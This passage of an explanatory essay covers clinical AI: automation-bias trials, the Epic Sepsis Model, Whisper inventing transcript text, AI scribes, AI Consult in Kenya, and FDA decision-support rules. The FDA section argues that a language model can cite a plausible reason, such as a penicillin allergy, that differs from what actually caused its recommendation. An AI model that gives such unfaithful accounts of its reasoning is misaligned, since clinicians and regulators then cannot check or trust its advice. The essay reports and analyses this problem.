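To spot the fault from a heat map, a clinician would have to notice that it highlighted the bones, realize that bone density reveals age, and suspect that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

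### Faulty advice from ChatGPT

A language model's errors appear in fluent medical text, which may be harder to doubt than a coloured patch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use conventional resources.

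The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Three reviewers who did not know the group assignments graded the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1 per cent in the group with some faulty ones.

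These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups scored equally in those cases, the faulty recommendations lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points in the affected cases. Some physicians may not have read the faulty recommendations, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether faulty recommendations made physicians do worse than they would have done alone. It also did not compare explanations. It does show that training, other sources and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to prevent harm. An untrained group might have done even worse, but the trial did not include one.

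Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

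A traffic light directs attention to the cases that need it but does not explain how ChatGPT reached its answer. It is closer to the certainty score that the Dutch clinicians wanted. The benefit may be smaller in practice because researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

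Six of the German trainees said they check the sources a model cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what happens when physicians do this. They built CORA, an assistant that retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they read CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

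Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. To separate good reliance from bad, Chanda and colleagues looked at the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
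| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician did not switch | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to trust CORA's answers more when they found a supporting source. When most of the physicians judging a question found at least one, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they did not. In the remaining 7 per cent of supported cases, physicians risk giving up a correct answer because a source seems to support CORA's wrong one.

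The figures cannot prove that the sources caused the switching, because the researchers did not randomly vary the sources, and a physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read them more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so some of the improvement might have come from the answers alone. The row for CORA's errors covers only 48 decisions. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the rule "trust the answer if the source supports it". A doctor also has to ask whether the source applies to her patient and whether another source supports a different diagnosis.

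### Why the experiments disagree

The main studies differ in how much of the advice given to clinicians was wrong. GPT-4 was right in most of the radiologists' cases, whereas half of the assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had biased predictions, and half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial were faulty. An explanation that made clinicians more willing to accept all advice would raise accuracy with GPT-4 and lower it with a biased model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that almost every kind of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to advice, but not necessarily how well they distinguish right advice from wrong.

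The tasks also differed. Spitzer and colleagues took their cases from a medical journal's image quiz, where each case has one answer. A radiologist who had not thought of a rare disease may recognize it once GPT-4 names it, because she can check the image for signs of it. Respiratory failure often has overlapping causes, and the X-ray may not show which ones are present. The hospital clinicians were also not radiologists, so they knew less about reading X-rays and were less able to check a heat map.

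A written explanation can state a reason that readers would have to guess from a heat map. But more information is not always better, as the ranked lists show. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. They draw on research from the 1970s in which people overlooked causes missing from a diagram of possible faults.

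Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found a similar pattern in treatment. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs in up to six difficult sepsis cases. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. Each physician received a model's advice in one of three formats. The model did badly on these cases, and physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have made an optimal choice only 31.8 per cent of the time.

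| Advice | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only significant difference between formats was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, and no format was significantly better than no advice. The physicians' choices were still far better than the poor recommendations they received. They often chose a treatment close to a poor recommendation but not the same, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. One physician wrote of spending longer on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching. A single recommendation may challenge a doctor to reconsider the case, while several conflicting options draw her attention to the software. Some participants found conflicting options frustrating.

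But physicians did not reliably recognise bad advice. They chose the exact treatment that the model recommended in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Doctors can also partly correct a treatment recommendation, for example by giving somewhat less fluid than the model recommends. Diagnosis often has no such middle option, as when the choice is between pneumonia and a clot.

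Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and did badly with faulty advice, while the sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds and improved on the advice they received. However, none of these experiments randomly varied the time limit, so a rushed doctor might still read written reasoning less critically than the radiologists did. The timing of advice could matter too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis more than suggestions made after physicians had formed a view, but *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or second opinion.

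Medical experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The German trainees who thought checking requires knowledge were probably right, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 13.6 years in medicine, which may help explain why they rejected most wrong diagnoses from GPT-4 unless the diagnoses came in a list.

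### What written cases cannot show

In a written case, someone has already gathered the important facts, and the doctor cannot obtain more. On a real ward, she could notice the scar from a breathless man's knee replacement, ask him about it and order a scan, so she might catch errors that participants in an experiment miss. But she would also have other patients waiting, incomplete notes and frequent interruptions, which could make her less careful.

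In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a diagnostic assistant in conditions somewhat closer to practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some, the assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Its maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their three suggestions in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 per cent longer.

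The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations, which gave the researchers a baseline that most experiments lack. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not. The difference was not significant, but the baseline shows that doctors often agree with a wrong answer by coincidence. The 30 per cent of radiologists who agreed with GPT-4's wrong reasoning, and the 63 to 80 per cent who agreed with its wrong lists, therefore probably include some who would have made the same mistakes alone.

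Experiments also tend to include unusually many model errors. An attentive doctor may become suspicious within an hour if a model is wrong in half of the cases, but if it is wrong once in 200 cases, checking seems pointless for months. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build trust in their system, but one session cannot show how carefully a doctor will read explanations after a year of mostly good advice.

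Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of safety. Spitzer and colleagues counted every wrong diagnosis equally and did not assess potential harm, although missing a clot can kill a patient and some other mistakes don't change the treatment. These experiments also cannot establish how much influence an error would still have after further tests, a colleague's opinion or a second look the next morning. At least one trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable sign in physicians' notes that they had simply adopted what the chatbot wrote.

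## Records of systems used on patients

Hospitals have used opaque systems on millions of patients, and researchers have later checked some of the results. The best-documented system is a formula for predicting sepsis, not a generative model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is one of the main causes of death in American hospitals.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patients' records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the software can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes this first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, a simple kind of model. It was opaque mainly because Epic kept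 its proprietary formula secret. Otherwise, doctors could have examined its weights, much as researchers examined the weight on asthma in the pneumonia project.

Epic's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

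Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that saw only the AUC could not tell which definition had been used to calculate it.

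*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that another cause was the use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so a model that responds to the order can do well on old records while giving her no new information. The chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs create the same problem. A doctor who could read the list of inputs and their weights might have questioned the antibiotics input before anyone used the model.

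Testing also exposed the model's poor accuracy, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the model as one of its cases for examining an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly has the job of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system.

Later studies found that accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. Hospitals therefore could not assume that Epic's figures applied to their own patients, even though the figures were achievable at some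 sites.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. For each health system, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score |
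|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at all four sites, although it is more complex and harder to read. This supports the view that careful validation can matter more than a simple formula. But the validation has to be local, because with these thresholds a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. The last column also matters because Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and some patients already have sepsis by then.

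False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original version.

### Invented passages in Whisper transcripts

Whisper, a generative speech recognition model from OpenAI, produces a transcript token by token, as a language model does, and it can keep adding fluent text when nobody is speaking.

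In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for Whisper transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than a human transcript of the same recording. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second.

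Manual checks confirmed that Whisper had invented text in its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent. Of the affected transcripts, 38 per cent contained harmful content, such as violence or a made-up relationship or health condition. The true rate may be higher, since the method misses any invention that Whisper repeats word for word.

The recordings averaged ten seconds. At the same rate, a ten-minute consultation would contain nearly one invented passage on average. This estimate is probably too high for most clinics, because about 40 per cent of the recordings came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia pause for longer, and Whisper invented more text when recordings contained longer silences.

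OpenAI warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but medical companies built products on it. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study. Nabla had trained its version further on medical language, and it required clinicians to edit and approve each note. But the tool erased the original audio, for what the company called "data safety reasons". A former OpenAI engineer objected that errors can't be caught without the original audio to check against.

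The objection is right, and it would hold even if engineers understood Whisper much better, because checking a transcript means comparing it with what people said. If the breathless man falls silent for a few seconds and the software adds "I'm still taking the blood thinners", the sentence is plausible and reads like the rest of the transcript. His doctor may remember that he never said it if she reviews the note at once, but she may not after seeing twenty more patients. A colleague who reads the note a month later can find out whether he said it only by asking him.

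Deleting the audio also prevents anyone from verifying the system, because an auditor needs the recordings to count the errors in the seven million transcripts, or to rerun the software and look for passages that change. Patient privacy is a good reason not to keep every recording forever, but a hospital could keep each one until the clinician has signed the note, and keep a random sample for longer if patients agree.

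Later versions of Whisper have the same fault. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used steering to adjust the same version's internal features. This reduced the rate on their own set of recordings without speech from 87 to 27 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Steering has worked less well on radiology reports, perhaps because the correct output for a recording with no speech is always the same, while the correct report differs from patient to patient.

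### Error rates of AI note writers

An AI scribe turns a consultation into a draft medical note. *Beyond human ears* (2025) cites studies that found relatively low hallucination rates, around 1 to 3 per cent, but warns that the rates depend on how hallucination is defined. Some researchers count only false statements, while others also count omissions and inconsistencies.

AI scribes commonly omit information. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products for primary care and found that all six omitted some information.

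A low error rate per item can still affect many patients. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that processed video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 items (about 2 per cent) wrong in simulated medication histories. It recorded one patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. If a history had 20 items and errors were independent, about 35 per cent of histories would contain at least one error. The real share would be lower if errors clustered, and some did, because the scribe repeatedly confused the same combination drugs.

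A clinician's review cannot catch every error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two products on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One product carried 11 of them into its notes, and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in translating the patient's words, of which the first product carried over eight and the second all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would hear the same wrong translation, so the note would look correct. A second interpreter could find the mistake by listening to the recording.

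Few records from real clinics include an independent check. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians formally evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians audited their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. They thought the scribe was safe as long as someone examined every note, but clinicians who miss an error when signing a note may well miss it again when auditing it.

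### AI Consult at clinics in Kenya

The strongest evidence in favour of an opaque model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points during a visit, but the officer makes every decision. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer may open, or red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

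*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of the officers at these clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
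|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22 to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1 to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% |

Many errors remained. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit. Their reliance on notes, without seeing the patients, is a more serious concern because officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors.

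The benefit depended on management as well as the model. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent.

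Penda also ran AI Consult for the officers without access but hid its alerts from them, so the researchers could compare the alerts with what happened. One of these officers saw a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate who later died. The hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with access. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts. The researchers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm.

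Patients in the AI Consult group were not significantly more likely to report feeling better than those in the other group. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered a call about a week after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8 per cent in the AI Consult group had not improved, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group.

A later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), used patients' health as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45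 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Expert reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with AI Consult. One innocent explanation for the contrast with the patients' results is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer does. Better notes are therefore weak evidence of better health.

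The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts thought the officer's decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified in 28 per cent of cases. Since most of the advice was good, ignoring it was probably a more common mistake than trusting it too much.

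No serious harm in either study was traceable to the tool, but the trial is too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, finding no such harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560. The result also applies only to one version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

Nobody could say how GPT-4o produced an alert at Penda, but each alert included a reason and a suggested action, and the officer could often check the reason by examining the patient. The Penda results therefore don't show that explanations are unnecessary. In a report from Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find a child's heart problem that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the problem. Neither study compared alerts with and without reasons, so their results don't show how much the reasons helped.

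### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In a Utah pilot, software from Nolla Health assesses a patient's acne and prescribes a treatment from a short list of creams and gels, without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how the pilot gradually removes the clinician from most decisions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made, until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

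If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for software that prescribes mild skin creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or leave acne untreated. But 500 patients are too few to test software that prescribes blood thinners, because a fatal error in one of every 1,000 patients would be unacceptable and yet would probably not appear in the sample.

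These limits depend on physicians noticing every error, but in the first stage they see the software's choice before making their own, which makes automation bias more likely. Penda's method of running the software unseen would be a better test, because physicians could prescribe first and compare afterwards. Agreement with a physician also does not show that the patient's skin improved. A physician who sees only what the patient submitted may miss what the software misses, such as a rash that is not acne.

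The weekly sample is most useful for detecting a sudden change, such as one after an update, if the sample is large enough. If physicians checked 20 patients a week, an error affecting one patient in 50 would be absent from two-thirds of the weekly samples.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the software's outputs cause, so a patient can hold the company responsible even if nobody can explain the prescription. The agreement lasts 12 months, limits the company to the services in its proposal and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. It also allows the company to share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. This is a reasonable way to test a narrow, low-risk task without explanations, as long as the company restarts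 the count whenever it changes the model.

### How few devices have trials on patients

Trials like the one in Kenya are very rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
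| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The search may have missed trials that were registered outside the United States or did not name the device. Some devices do not need a trial of this kind. For example, if software only measures the size of a tumour on a scan, comparing its measurements with a specialist's may be sufficient. Most of the cleared devices analyse images and are not generative, so the figures provide little direct evidence about language models.

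Most of these devices have no track record, which weakens the case for accepting black boxes on that basis. London's version of that case depends on prospective trials, and Lunde could not find even a registered one for 1,323 of the 1,357 devices.

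## What regulators require to be explained and verified

The FDA had cleared or approved every device in Lunde's search, but some medical software never goes through such a review. In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves. For generative devices that do need a review, the FDA is considering competence tests that would not require anyone to explain how the model works. European law requires both evidence of performance and some transparency, but neither US nor European rules clearly require an explanation to reflect accurately how the model produced its output.

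### Four criteria for avoiding device regulation

Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency's current interpretation, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It is guidance, so it does not bind developers, but it tells them when to expect enforcement. Clinical decision support falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

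1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
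4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

Under the first and third criteria, many generative models count as devices even if their outputs can be fully explained. MAIRA-2 drafts reports from X-rays, so a product built on it would be a device. A chatbot that recommends treatments to patients would also be a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

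Under the fourth criterion, the developer of a model that works from written records and advises doctors does not have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective if doctors can review the basis of its advice. Otherwise, the developer may still sell it, but the rules for medical devices apply. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under those rules by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

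This arrangement assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will catch its errors, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that. The criterion also concerns the software's intended purpose, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors review the recommendations.

### What developers should disclose

The FDA recommends that developers give doctors six kinds of information to satisfy the fourth criterion:

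| Information | What a doctor can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Whether the software is meant for this case |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Whether the software had the right information |
| General method, such as expert opinion, statistics or machine learning | What kind of evidence lies behind the advice |
| Data used in development | Whether the data included patients like hers |
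| Results of validation studies | How often the software is right, and in which groups nobody has tested it |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | Whether to accept this recommendation |

Developers can use another approach if it lets doctors review the basis of the advice. The agency wants an adequate plain-language account of the underlying sources even when the software is complex or proprietary.

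Only the last row of the table is about the individual patient. The agency adds that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. One of the agency's examples of acceptable software lists treatment options for kidney failure from named guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each, and points out any expected information missing from her record.

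A large dataset and a summary of performance are not enough to meet the fourth criterion, as two examples of software that fails it show. In the first, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails because doctors do not know exactly which information it takes from the record, cannot tell whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, and have no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

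In the second example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. Doctors know which patient details it considers, but they cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. The software is therefore a device, even if the studies are excellent.

### Urgent decisions

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The FDA's examples of regulated software include alerts for stroke, sepsis and possible heart attacks, so an alert like the one from the Epic Sepsis Model would count as a device function.

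FDA staff explained at a town hall in March, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software used in acute care can still be exempt if the doctor has enough time to consider its recommendation. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours does not leave enough time, but some other 24-hour predictions might.

This use of explanation is sensible because a doctor treating a patient in shock cannot read the studies behind an alert, so someone must check beforehand how often the alert is right. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which might answer a question about long-term cholesterol treatment and then one about a collapsing patient. The developer can describe the intended use as non-urgent, but the model may still answer the urgent question.

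### What changed after 2022

The four criteria are part of the statute and have not changed since the FDA's previous final guidance in 2022, but the FDA says its interpretation of them has changed. Urgency used to count against software under both the third and fourth criteria and now counts only under the fourth. The agency also clarified which measurements count as a "pattern" and advised developers to put the most useful information first so that doctors are not overloaded.

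The most important change for language models is that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends only one option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The same terms apply to software that gives a single risk score. Software that recommends one option still fails the third criterion, because a specific treatment or diagnosis directs the doctor instead of giving her options. It legally remains a device, so the agency could change this policy without a new law.

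Small changes in what the software does can bring it back under the agency's oversight, as these pairs of examples from the guidance show:

| Rules not enforced | Rules enforced |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
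| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

### Applying the criteria to a single treatment from a language model

Suppose a hospital's language model reads the notes of a stable patient with pneumonia and recommends one antibiotic. The model meets the first criterion if it uses the radiologist's written report and does not analyse the X-ray.

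The second criterion is less clear. The patient's notes and published guidelines count as medical information, but a language model also draws on its training text, which can include unreliable websites. In one of the agency's examples, software that summarizes radiology findings loses its favourable treatment if it relies on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. The guidance does not specify whether a model's training text counts as such information. If it does, most general-purpose language models would fail the criterion, even when they retrieve good guidelines.

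Under the third criterion, the developer would have to rely on the agency's policy for single recommendations, which applies only if no other antibiotic is clinically appropriate. The guidance does not specify who decides this. Running the model several times on the same case would be an easy check. If it recommends one drug in six runs out of ten and another in four, either some of its answers are wrong or there is more than one reasonable choice. Ten identical answers would be much weaker evidence that only one drug is appropriate, since models can be consistent even on questions where physicians disagree.

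The model's opacity matters most for the fourth criterion. Suppose the developer discloses that the model recommended an acceptable antibiotic in 94 per cent of 2,000 test cases (invented figures). The doctor knows that about six in every 100 recommendations are likely to be wrong if her patients resemble those in the test, but she cannot tell whether the recommendation for this patient is one of them. Information about development and validation therefore helps her decide whether to use the model, but it does not reveal the basis of this recommendation.

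To judge the recommendation, she needs something like "the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the hospital's guideline recommends doxycycline in such cases". She can check both statements. Whether such an explanation would satisfy the criterion depends on whether "basis" means the evidence that justifies the recommendation or whatever caused the model to produce it.

In the kidney software, the match between the patient and the guideline both justifies the options and determines which ones appear. With a language model, the justification it gives can differ from the cause of its recommendation. The model might have chosen doxycycline because an earlier note mentioned it, and then cited the allergy as the reason. The model can meet the criterion by citing good sources if "basis" means justification, but no current language model can reliably meet it if "basis" means cause.

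The FDA's wording could mean that software must show either what caused a recommendation or what justifies it. The mammogram software fails partly because doctors cannot see which variables "influenced" its recommendations, which suggests cause. The depression software fails because it does not give doctors the studies or show how they match the patient, which fits justification better. When someone asked about language models at the town hall, the FDA replied only that they may qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review.

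Justification is the more practical reading, because the doctor is supposed to use her own judgement. But it gives developers a poor incentive. A company whose model writes convincing reasons may avoid the agency review that could reveal the model's errors, while a company that admits it cannot explain its model's outputs has to undergo that review. The agency could reduce this problem by asking for an experiment in which some recommendations are wrong. If doctors who see the model's reasons accept the wrong recommendations as often as doctors who see only the recommendations, the reasons have not made independent review possible. The agency notes in its guidance that some developers may need usability testing, but makes no specific recommendations on what the tests should show.

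The man with the suspected clot is an easier case. A clot in the lung can kill quickly, so software that diagnoses it in an emergency department would probably fail the fourth criterion, as the heart attack and stroke examples do. The policy on single answers would not apply, because for a diagnosis it requires the alternatives to be highly improbable, and pneumonia is a reasonable alternative in his case.

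### The FDA's proposal to assess competence

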